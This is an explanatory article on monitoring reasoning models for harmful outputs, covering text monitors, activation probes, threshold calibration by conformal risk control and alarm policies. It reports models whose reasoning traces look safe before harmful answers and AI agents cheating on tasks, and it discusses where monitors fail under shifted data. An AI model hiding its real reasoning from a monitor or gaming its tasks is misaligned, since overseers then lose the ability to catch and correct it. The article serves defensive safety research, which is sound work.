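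The labels are also harder to assign while the model is reasoning than afterwards. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, and as an empty disclaimer if harmful instructions follow. Claude saw the whole trace when it labelled each sentence. A live monitor can't see what comes next, so it will mislabel some sentences like this one however good it is. The tested detectors had even less context because they judged each sentence separately. Giving them the earlier sentences would probably help.

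Even a perfect text monitor might get little warning before a model starts on a harmful task. Kakkar and colleagues examined the five sentences before each trace first began to carry out the task. In 70% of the traces that reached this point, those sentences contained neither safety concerns nor reasoning that excused compliance, so a monitor would often have to act on the harmful content itself.

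*AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) scores whole reasoning steps instead. It focuses on advice that is dangerous because of the situation, such as telling someone who is driving to reply to a text message. Its scorer rates each step for coherence with the earlier steps and, separately, for safety. In a test with a natural mix of safe and unsafe steps, it had an F1 of 0.81 for safety, compared with 0.64 for the best existing model. Its training data came from the same source as the test, which gave it an advantage. It was also least accurate on the middle steps, where a runtime monitor would do much of its checking.

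AURA doesn't stop reasoning partway. The model first drafts two responses and criticises them, then writes several new candidates with that criticism in its prompt. AURA selects the candidate with the highest average score over its *t* steps:

candidate score = (1/*t*) × Σ (coherence + safety)

Averaging can hide a dangerous step. Suppose two seven-step candidates are equally coherent and the scorer rates safety from 0 to 1. A candidate with six perfect steps and one that scores 0 averages 0.86 for safety, and beats one that scores 0.8 throughout. High coherence can also make up for low safety. (SFCoT, a system covered later, uses a weighted score.)

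When AURA ranked candidates from Qwen2.5-7B without self-critique, a judge model rated 34% of responses at least as safe as the reference responses, up from 28%. With self-critique and eight candidates, the share rose to 71%, so the step scores alone seem to explain only a small part of the improvement. The tests also used ordinary instruction-tuned models that wrote up to seven short steps on request. It is unclear whether the scorer would work on a reasoning model's trace, which can run to thousands of tokens.

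### When the trace doesn't show what drives the answer

The main objection to all of these methods is that the trace may not show what produces the answer. A model can leave out the considerations that matter or give misleading ones, and reading the text more carefully won't reveal the real ones. *TraceGuard* (2026), which checks whether earlier evidence supports each reasoning step, acknowledges this limit of its method. A monitor that reads only the trace would miss the harmful answers described in the previous section, which follow safe-looking traces.

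The usual reply is that a monitor can be useful even if it misses some harmful answers. If 60% of harmful answers follow reasoning with visible warning signs, a monitor that catches those cases with few false alarms is worth having. OpenAI found that a monitor was far better at catching AI agents that cheat on their tasks when it could read their reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI has also described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this may not last.

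I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it depends on the share of visible cases staying high.

That share could fall without any change in the monitor's old test results. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A high risk score is still a good reason to act, but a low score is weak evidence that the answer will be safe. Probes that read the main model's activations may catch some of what the text leaves out.

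## Scoring risk from the model's internal activations

A linear probe computes a risk score from a weighted sum of a model's activations, so running it takes almost no compute. Chan and colleagues found that probes were better than monitors that read the reasoning at predicting whether an answer would be safe. But the prompt alone may have been enough to make much of that prediction, which would make the result weaker evidence for monitoring the reasoning.

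### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them. Call the list at token *t* in a chosen layer *hₜ*. Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many requests and save *hₜ* at chosen points in each trace.
2. Label each saved list with the outcome: *y* = 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 if it was safe.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best predict the labels.
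4. Apply the same *w* and *b* to new activations as the model generates text.

The result is a probability at each token:

risk score after *t* tokens = σ(*w* · *hₜ* + *b*), where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵘ)

The product *w* · *hₜ* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Adding the constant gives a total, which σ converts into a number between 0 and 1. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.6, the total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the risk score would be 0.62.

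Fitting the regression means minimising the average of this penalty over the training examples, where *p* is the predicted probability:

penalty = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

A harmful answer that the probe scored at 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, while one scored at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights.

A probe's training labels determine what it detects. Zhu and colleagues' probe learned from labels on requests, but a probe that predicts whether the model will comply must be trained on labeled answers.

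### Probes compared with people and text monitors

Chan and colleagues tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three were from the s1.1 series, and two were made by training other developers' base models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The prompts came from StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, three collections of requests that a safe model should refuse.

To get many examples from each trace, Chan and colleagues cut it after every sentence and had the model write a new answer from each shortened version. The benchmark's judge model labelled the answers. With traces limited to 500 tokens, the 313 StrongREJECT prompts gave 10,263 pairs of traces and answers for s1.1-7B. The probe used the last layer's activations at the end of each sentence, compressed to 50 numbers to reduce the risk of memorising the training data. They tested the probe on prompts left out of its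 training data.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for s1.1-7B. ModernBERT is a small text classifier that they trained on the same task.

| Monitor | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the trace | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Benchmark's harm classifier, reading the trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| ModernBERT, reading the trace | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
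| Chance baseline | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

These scores measure how well each monitor finds safe answers, whereas most F1 scores in this field measure how well a monitor finds harmful ones. The chance baseline randomly labels answers safe at the rate found in the training data, so its score of 27.0 implies that about 27% of the answers were safe. Labelling every answer safe would score 42.5, only 1.1 points below ModernBERT's 43.6.

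If the probe made equal numbers of each kind of mistake, a score of 69.1 would mean it caught about 89% of harmful answers and flagged about 31% of safe ones. Those safe answers were replies to harmful prompts, so stopping them would do little damage. The tests included no harmless requests, so the false alarm rate in ordinary use is unknown.

The probe had the highest F1 for all five models, but its lead depends partly on the measure. By PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all thresholds, the best version of the harm classifier beat the probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 61.1 to 54.2, and roughly matched it on two other models.

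Seven computer science graduate students also tried the task, on 60 examples. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and those who had seen none averaged 57. GPT-4.1 did worse than the probe even with the same 100 examples in its prompt. If the 60 examples had the same proportion of safe answers as the full set, only about 16 were safe, so a few different judgements could have changed the students' scores considerably.

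A better-trained text monitor might narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the probe's training data, but OpenAI's moderation policy blocked it. The large text models therefore had at most 100 examples to learn from, while the main probe had thousands.

### How early the probe can predict the answer

The first section's early prediction, made after 20 sentences of reasoning, came from s1.1-7B with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Such traces averaged 239 sentences, so an answer up to 50 sentences ahead was usually one the model wrote from a shortened trace, and a user might have seen a different answer.

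Predictions improved as the probe received more of the reasoning. For answers 50 sentences ahead, F1 was 35 to 40 after five or fewer sentences of reasoning and 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences. When Chan and colleagues predicted the answer that followed the full trace, F1 rose from about 50 before any reasoning to 75–80 at the end. They concluded that a reliable prediction needs about half the trace.

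The researchers never used the probe to stop a model, so these results don't show that it would reduce harmful outputs. They also tested only refusals, in models that had received no further safety training after learning to reason. Even a good prediction doesn't show the best place to intervene, as a later section on editing activations explains.

### Whether the prompt alone would be enough

Chan and colleagues did not train a probe on the prompt alone. If such a probe did nearly as well as theirs, developers could screen requests before the model started reasoning, and a fall in harmful outputs would be evidence that prompt screening works but little evidence that runtime monitoring helps.

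The nearest available figure is the probe's F1 of about 50 before any reasoning. That is close to GPT-4.1-nano's 52.1 after reading the trace, although the two scores come from different sets of answers. The probe was trained on traces, and one trained on prompts would probably score higher, so the improvement from 50 to 75–80 may overstate how much the reasoning helps.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that, even with reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts before the reasoning started. However, recognising a harmful request is easier than predicting whether the model will comply, and the method would miss harm that becomes apparent only through reasoning.

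Reasoning does change whether some answers are harmful. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful queries with reasoning turned off and then on. With reasoning on, the share of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. A prompt probe might still predict many of these failures by learning which kinds of prompt lead to harmful answers when the model reasons.

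The shortened traces are a cleaner test of whether a probe's score depends on the reasoning. Suppose one prompt leads to a safe answer when the trace stops after ten sentences and a harmful answer when it stops after 30. A prompt-only probe gives both cases the same score, so any ability to tell them apart must come from the reasoning. Researchers can also directly compare probes applied before and after the trace. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) probes activations at both points, though to detect answers driven by a hint in the prompt rather than harmful answers.

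### Probe trajectories

A probe's score can change sharply from one token to the next. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that scores based only on the latest token moved by 0.26 on average at each step. These scores had an average AUROC of 72.0, which is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 50.

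Keeping the strongest signals seen so far raised the average to 92.5. For each layer, the calculation is:

*uₜ* = max(φ(*h₁*), φ(*h₂*), …, φ(*hₜ*))

layer score = *w* · *uₜ* + *b*

Here φ is a small neural network that turns activations into features, and the maximum is taken separately for each feature. Some weights are negative, so the score can fall as well as rise. The system combines the scores from a dozen or more layers and uses σ to convert the result into a probability. The full system is no longer a linear probe and has 46 to 86 million parameters.

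Computing this probability at every token produces a trajectory. Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarised each trajectory with features such as its slope, its peak and the time it spent above 0.7, then trained a second classifier on those features. The features that best predicted harm described where the score settled at the end. Accuracy also improved over roughly the first 1,000 tokens of reasoning, which is some evidence that the reasoning contains information beyond the prompt.

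They found a safe-looking trace before a harmful answer in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Li and colleagues used a stricter definition of harm and found a rate of at most 1.69%. Some of the cases seem mild. In one, the trace contains plans for harmless prank calls, and the answer suggests pretending to be a stranded hiker. A guard model supplied the labels, so some mismatches may be labelling errors.

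At a false alarm rate of 5%, the probe and the trajectory classifier each caught about 40% of these cases. Checking activations therefore caught some harmful answers that checking the text missed, but most would still have reached the user.

The trajectory classifier's largest gains came where the ordinary probe was weakest. In the 34 of 112 combinations of model and data where the probe had an AUROC below 70, the classifier scored 21.7 points higher on average. But the classifier also had better training labels, based on what each model did, while the ordinary probe learned from existing examples pasted into a template. On the WildGuard test set, the classifier averaged 96.4 and the ordinary probe 91.8. Probes trained on the models' own labelled outputs averaged 96.0, so better labels could explain nearly all of the improvement on that dataset.

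Chrabąszcz and colleagues also report that their probes outperformed large language models that read the reasoning trace. The comparison favours the probes because they used activations from both the prompt and the reasoning, while the language models received only the reasoning.

### The cost of reusing activations

A probe uses numbers that the main model has already computed, whereas a separate guard model has to process all the text again. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a guard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In the study's tests on requests about biological weapons, a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. A retrained copy of the main model's last layer did slightly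 better than a classifier a quarter of the main model's size.

In their illustrative estimates, the probe used 0.1% as much computation as the main model, and the retrained layer used 4.25%. The real figures depend on details that Anthropic keeps confidential.

The best low-compute probe scored every token and kept a running average that weighted the latest score and the previous average equally. Its final score was the highest value this average reached. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt.

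A probe can also decide which requests need a more expensive check. If *C₁* and *C₂* are the costs of the two checks and *f* is the share of harmless requests that the probe passes on, the cost per harmless request is:

total cost = *C₁* + *f* × *C₂*

If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second check uses as much as the main model, and 5% of requests are passed on, the two checks add 5.1% to the main model's compute. Cunningham and colleagues found that this arrangement could use less than a tenth of the compute needed to check every request with the larger classifier, with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers++ also uses a probe this way. If the probe misses a harmful request, the stronger classifier never checks it, and Cunningham and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the probe. They also tested only prompts, so their results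 are weak evidence of accuracy on reasoning traces.

### Two designs that score text during generation

*AERIC* (2026) describes a probe for harm that isn't obvious from individual words, such as bad advice in a supportive tone. It combines three linear scores at each token:

*gₜ* = *fₜ* − α*cₜ* + β*rₜ*

The first score, *fₜ*, estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. The second, *cₜ*, measures signs of a safe or supportive reply and lowers the total. The third, *rₜ*, measures whether the activations have moved away from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe replies. The constants α and β set the weights of the last two scores. AERIC then smooths the total over time, using 30% of the current value and 70% of the previous average.

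The three scores have only 387 trained parameters in total. On a test of harmful advice, the AUROC was 68.7 with *fₜ* alone, 84.3 after adding *cₜ*, and 85.8 with all three. Monitoring increased response time by 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate guard model. These timings were measured on answers of up to 64 tokens with reasoning turned off.

AERIC's results also suggest that it relies heavily on the prompt. On HarmBench, it flagged 64% of Qwen3-8B's responses within 64 tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 11%. Nearly nine in ten of AERIC's flags came within the first eight tokens, when a response rarely contains anything harmful yet. The test counted flags whether or not Qwen3-8B complied with the request, so Qwen3Guard-Stream's lower rate could partly reflect refusals that it correctly did not flag.

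*PGuard* combines activations from three layers, with weights that change at each token. Some versions also keep a running memory of earlier tokens, which raised the average F1 on responses from 79.5 to as much as 86.0 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a 122-billion-parameter model, PGuard reduced output speed by 0.82% to 2.26%.

Of the unsafe responses PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. This figure excludes the responses it missed, and it is again unclear how much the prompt contributed to the result.

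PGuard takes little compute to run, but it raised more false alarms than the guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. Its best version for Qwen3-8B had a higher average F1 on responses (85.8 versus 83.0), but it flagged about 4.5% of responses to two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, roughly ten times the guard model's rate. Developers could send flagged responses to a second model for review, as Cunningham and colleagues do with prompts.

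### New data, new models and access to the weights

Probes can fail badly on data that differs from their training set. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on Aegis, another safety dataset. AUROC ranged from 72.0 to 87.5 for the Qwen and Llama models, but only reached 46.2 and 30.7 for the two Gemma models. At 30.7, the probe usually gave safe cases higher risk scores than harmful ones.

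Training the trajectory classifier on Aegis raised the worst result to 93.3 without changing the underlying probe. The information the classifier needed was therefore still in the activations, but recovering it required labelled examples from the new source. After release, a developer may not know that users' requests have changed, and is even less likely to have labels for them.

Changing models creates a similar problem because PGuard needs new layer selection and training for each model, even within the same family. A text monitor can at least run on a new model's output without changes. Access to activations can also be an obstacle. Anyone can get them from an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model usually can't, so they depend on the developer to build the probe and report how well it works.

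Scores from different probes may not be interchangeable, even on the same model. On Qwen3-8B, PGuard's three versions had thresholds of 0.37, 0.47 and 0.77 for responses that encourage violence or self-harm, so a score of 0.5 would trigger only the first two.

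## Setting the threshold and the rules for stopping

A sensible way to set the threshold is to decide how often the monitor may be wrong, then use labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps it within that limit. A builder can't choose a threshold from the scale alone, because scores from different monitors aren't comparable.

A threshold set from only a few harmless traces will, on average, produce a higher false alarm rate on new traces than on those few. Suppose a builder runs the monitor on 20 harmless traces and sets the threshold at the second-highest score. Only one of the 20 traces (5%) scores above it, but new traces of the same kind would set off the monitor 9.5% of the time on average.

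### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple correction. The builder collects *n* calibration cases, which are labelled examples used only to set the threshold, and gives each one a loss between 0 and 1 for how badly the monitor did. If *R* is the average loss at some threshold, that threshold is acceptable when:

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R* + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

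The second term acts like one extra case on which the monitor did as badly as possible.

Suppose the builder has 199 harmless traces and wants a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The loss is 1 if the monitor flags a trace at any point and 0 if it never does. If it flags *k* traces, *R* is *k*/199, and the condition becomes:

(199/200) × (*k*/199) + 1/200 = (*k* + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05

So *k* can be at most 9. The builder records the highest score that each trace reaches, sorts these peaks, and sets the threshold at the tenth highest. If there are no ties, exactly nine peaks exceed it.

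The formula works because the peak of a new harmless trace of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 200 peaks. The trace sets off the monitor only if its peak ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

The same formula can limit missed detections if the builder uses harmful traces instead and counts a loss of 1 for each one the monitor never flags. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated monitors both ways in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. When they kept missed detections low, the false alarm rate was high. A builder who limits one error therefore has to accept whatever rate of the other error results from the score.

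Conformal risk control also needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. False alarms meet this condition, because lowering the threshold can add flags but never remove them. Harmful final answers may not meet it once the system starts redirecting the reasoning, since intervening earlier could make some answers worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail almost completely for losses that don't meet the condition. A builder can therefore use the basic method to limit false alarms, but can't assume that it limits the harm left after an intervention.

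### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 traces that the builder might have drawn. The real false alarm rate would be above 5% for a little less than half of those sets, and above 7% for about one in ten.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter rule, under which the builder can be 95% confident that the rate is within the limit. With 199 traces and a 5% limit, it allows only four false alarms instead of nine. It also needs more examples before it can set any threshold at all:

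| Limit on false alarms | Fewest harmless traces for the average guarantee | Fewest for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer traces than this, the only safe choice is a monitor that never raises an alarm. Gao ran into this problem when testing web-browsing agents with only 23 independent harmless calibration cases. The false alarm rate was zero, but a monitor that was switched off would score the same, so Gao reports that the test had no valid threshold. A limit on missed detections has the opposite problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that with too few harmful examples, the monitor has to block everything.

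A limit on false alarms also does not show how much harm the monitor catches. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an AI agent through outside text, one of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 92. But at the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no builder would use.

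The choice of loss matters just as much. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, counts a loss when an action is harmful and the system lets it through. With a target of 1%, at most 1% of all proposed actions should be both harmful and allowed. If the system blocks half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those it allows could be harmful. If fewer than 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a system that blocks nothing can meet the target.

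*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies similar mathematics to a system that rewrites risky passages, but defines risk as the guard model's estimate of how unsafe the output is. The bound therefore limits only that estimate, which is the same problem as using one classifier as both monitor and judge.

### How repeated checks add up

Even a low false alarm rate per check can add up over a long trace, as in the first section's example. If each of *m* checks has an independent false alarm rate *p*, the rate for the whole trace is:

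rate per trace = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If each of 50 independent checks has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. This is nearly all of the 5% allowance.

Real checks aren't independent, because each one rereads most of the same text. If they always agreed, the rate per trace would stay at 0.1%. However they are related, the rate can't exceed 50 × 0.1%, or 5%. The builder doesn't need to know where in this range the monitor falls. In the worked example, the loss already covers the whole trace, so the 5% limit does too.

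Calibrating the threshold only works if the calibration traces are as long as those the model will write for users. If the model starts writing longer traces, the monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm at the same threshold. Retrying failed tasks has the same effect, so Gao treats ten attempts at one task as a single case. A system that makes only one attempt would need a separate calibration.

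*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) shows how badly an uncalibrated rule can perform. It tested a rule that rejects a trace if a model, judging the reasoning one step at a time, objects to any step. Fable 5 wrongly rejected 3.3% of acceptable traces, whereas DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected 82.2%. Despite these false alarms, the rule missed more bad traces on average than judging each trace as a whole (42.2% compared with 38.3%).

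### When new requests differ from the calibration cases

Conformal risk control assumes that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any of the probabilities. The method works well when this is true. In one test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of 10% and got an average error of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

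Random splits make the calibration and test sets similar, but the data can differ more when users or tasks change. *ConformalGuard* (2026) set a 1% limit on false alarms using legitimate emails from one collection. On legitimate emails from another, the false alarm rate was 2.1% for one classifier and 0.6% for another, so the effect of the change depends partly on which score is used. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a much larger increase in false alarms. Its threshold flagged none of the 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. After the researchers changed the request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

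A threshold can miss its false-alarm target when the calibration and test tasks differ, even if they come from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, Gao's main probe had a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but it raised an alarm on safe attempts in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had been alike, the chance of a result that bad would have been about 0.2%.

Changing the model causes similar trouble. *CURA* (2026) applied its monitor for agents that use computers to a more capable model's work, and the false alarm rate tripled. The scores still ranked failures above successes reasonably often, with an AUROC of 71.7, but the threshold needed recalibrating.

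*Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the curated harmless prompts researchers use for calibration can differ substantially from real chatbot traffic. A developer can instead calibrate the false alarm rate on real traffic with few labels. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, almost everything the monitor flags is a false alarm, so the share of requests flagged is close to the false alarm rate. A sudden rise in that share is a good reason to recheck the threshold.

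Missed detections have no equivalent shortcut, because a developer has to find harmful cases before counting how many the monitor missed. Attackers also change their methods. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which monitors conversations for jailbreaks, left three of 13 attack strategies out of the calibration data. The guarantee then failed occasionally, although the monitor often performed well.

### A single threshold compared with sequential testing

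Conformal risk control can work with a simple monitor that raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses the threshold. Such a monitor ignores earlier scores, so it treats a trace with ten slightly worrying steps the same as a trace with one.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use the whole history instead. Their method, a form of sequential hypothesis testing, compares two explanations for the scores seen so far:

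*Mₜ* = probability of these scores if the output will be bad / probability of these scores if it will be good

If the scores are 20 times as likely under the first explanation, *Mₜ* is 20. If the probabilities were exact, raising an alarm only when *Mₜ* reaches 1/0.05 = 20 would keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however many times the system checked. But e-valuator estimates the ratio by training a small classifier for each step, and these estimates can be wrong. A second version therefore sets the threshold using the highest value *Mₜ* reaches in each successful calibration case.

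Schirmer and colleagues compared e-valuator with a single calibrated threshold, using the same scores for both. They tested the two methods on mathematical reasoning from the MATH dataset, harmful responses from FineHarm, and multi-turn conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, gives approximate results for a 20% limit on false alarms. The last two columns show the average share of a response or conversation completed when the monitor correctly raised an alarm.

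| Test | Caught by single threshold | Caught by e-valuator | Complete at alarm, single threshold | Complete at alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic red-teaming data | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple method did about as well on the first three tests. On the red-teaming data, it missed many more harmful conversations. Its apparent speed there is partly misleading because the average delay includes only the conversations each method caught, so a method that catches only the obvious cases can look fast. The history of scores should also help most when harm builds up over several turns.

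The quality of the score seems to matter more than the choice between these methods. The FineHarm scores came from the Streaming Content Monitor, which was trained on that dataset, while the red-teaming scores came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model. On MATH, Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the model's own confidence in its tokens, a score that needs no extra model. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, it caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for a separate model trained to check mathematics.

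Sadhuka and colleagues' own results favour e-valuator more strongly. They set a 40% limit on false alarms for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. E-valuator caught 78% of failures with a false alarm rate of 31%, while a single calibrated threshold caught 36% with a rate of 12%, less than a third of the limit. The single threshold may have stayed so far below the limit because the scores were probabilities that a language model wrote out as text. Such scores often cluster on a few round numbers, which leaves few useful places to put a threshold.

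That study measured correct answers rather than harm. Both studies used limits far above what a public chatbot could tolerate, and neither tested whether acting on the alarms led to safer outputs.

### Stopping when the model is confident or stuck

A system may also stop the reasoning because more of it is unlikely to help. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds on the model's confidence in its current answer. The model stops and gives that answer when its confidence rises above the upper threshold. If confidence falls below the lower one, the system assumes the model can't solve the problem and stops to save tokens.

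The lower threshold rises as the model uses more of its budget, because low confidence is normal early on. After *ωₜ* tokens out of a budget of *B*, the minimum confidence is:

minimum confidence = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*c*(*ωₜ* − *sB*)))

Here *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values the threshold can take, *c* sets how steeply it rises, and *s* sets when it rises. With a budget of 10,000 tokens and *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *c* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.5, the model needs a confidence of only 0.04 to continue after 2,000 tokens, but 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.3 would continue at 2,000 tokens and stop by 5,000.

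The upper threshold's loss is 1 if the model stops with a wrong answer. The lower threshold's loss is the share of steps, from the stopping point on, at which the model would have had the right answer. Wang and colleagues calibrated both thresholds on 50 competition mathematics problems and repeated this with 40 random splits of the data. The error rate on new problems often exceeded the limit without a correction for the small sample, but consistently stayed below it with the correction.

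The lower threshold saved little when three quarters of the problems were solvable, and much more when half or fewer were. It was also less reliable when the calibration problems needed shorter reasoning than the test problems, since its shape depends on length. (A later section compares learned stopping rules with a fixed token budget.)

Conformal Thinking limits wrong answers, not harmful ones. A model that has worked out correct instructions for something dangerous may be very confident, so the upper threshold would end its reasoning early and the user would get those instructions sooner. A system can combine this stopping rule with a safety monitor, but the monitor needs its own score and calibration, and it still has to check the answer after the reasoning stops early. The stopping rule would also shorten the traces, so the builder should calibrate the safety threshold with that rule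 switched on.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Even a well-calibrated threshold can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests would lead to harmful outputs, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%:

| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about one in 12. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and π the share of requests that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is:

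precision = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

For at least half of the flags to be correct, *d*/*f* must be at least (1 − π)/π. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this rule to predictions of violent crime and gives a required ratio of 99 when the event has a probability of 1%. In the example above, the required ratio is 999 and the monitor's is 90. To reach 999 with detection still at 90%, the builder would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.09%. Conformal risk control would need at least 1,109 harmless calibration traces to support that limit, and with exactly that many, the monitor couldn't flag any of them.

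Estimates of how rare harm is vary widely. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a figure of about 8% for the share of real user queries that are malicious. At that rate, 89% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. But models refuse many malicious queries, so not all of them lead to harmful outputs. OpenAI's estimate for harassment, mentioned earlier, was far lower than 8%. Precision looks even higher on test sets where half the prompts are harmful.

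The number of false alarms also depends on the kind of harmless request. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 87.9 on data in which 2% of cases were attacks. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for each correct one. When the harmless cases were all ordinary, 11.7% of its alarms were correct, compared with 3.9% when they were all chosen to resemble attacks.

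Only very low false alarm rates are practical, so the monitor with the highest overall accuracy may not be the best choice. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a safety classifier reason before deciding improved its overall accuracy. But at a 1% false alarm rate, one trained classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. Builders should compare monitors at the false alarm rate they plan to use.

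### Stopping, refusing or asking for a stronger check

How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what it does after each one. Ending generation takes the least compute because it saves the remaining tokens, but each false alarm leaves the user without an answer. In CURA's tests, stopping at a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate saved 28.3% of output tokens and lowered the share of fully completed tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, almost exactly the loss expected from stopping a tenth of the tasks that would have succeeded. Handing the flagged tasks on instead of stopping them avoided this loss.

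With a refusal, the user also gets no answer but at least learns why. Refusing is the better default when the trace is hidden, because stopping without a message would show the user nothing.

Withholding answers also has a basic limit, set out in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026). If a share μ of outputs is harmful, and at most a share α of delivered outputs may be harmful, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs. For example, if 40% of a model's outputs on a set of prompts are harmful, keeping the harmful share of delivered outputs to 5% means withholding at least 37% of all outputs, even with a perfect monitor. An intervention that changes what the model writes can avoid this limit by turning some harmful outputs into safe ones.

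Passing flagged cases to a stronger check is slower and costs more per case, but when harm is rare, it makes a much larger share of blocks correct. In the example with 100,000 requests, the second check would review only 1,089. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful cases and 5% of the harmless ones. The system would then block about 86 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, so 63% of its blocks would be correct, compared with 8% without the second check. The second check can only cancel alarms, so any limit on false alarms still holds, but the detection rate falls from 90% to about 86%.

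This estimate is probably optimistic, because the harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones that already looked dangerous to the first. If it confirmed 30% of them, the system would block about 300 harmless requests. (A later section looks at how companies use two-stage screening.)

An alarm can also affect more than one prompt. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a monitor that watches a stream of prompts and, after an alarm, sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. The ordinary guardrail still screens each prompt. This makes sense if an attacker is likely to try again, but a single false alarm sends every harmless prompt that follows for stricter review.

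A system can use different thresholds for different responses. Suppose that acting on a harmless request costs *a*, that failing to act on a harmful one costs *m*, and that the risk score is an accurate probability. If acting always prevents the harm, the system should act when:

risk score > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

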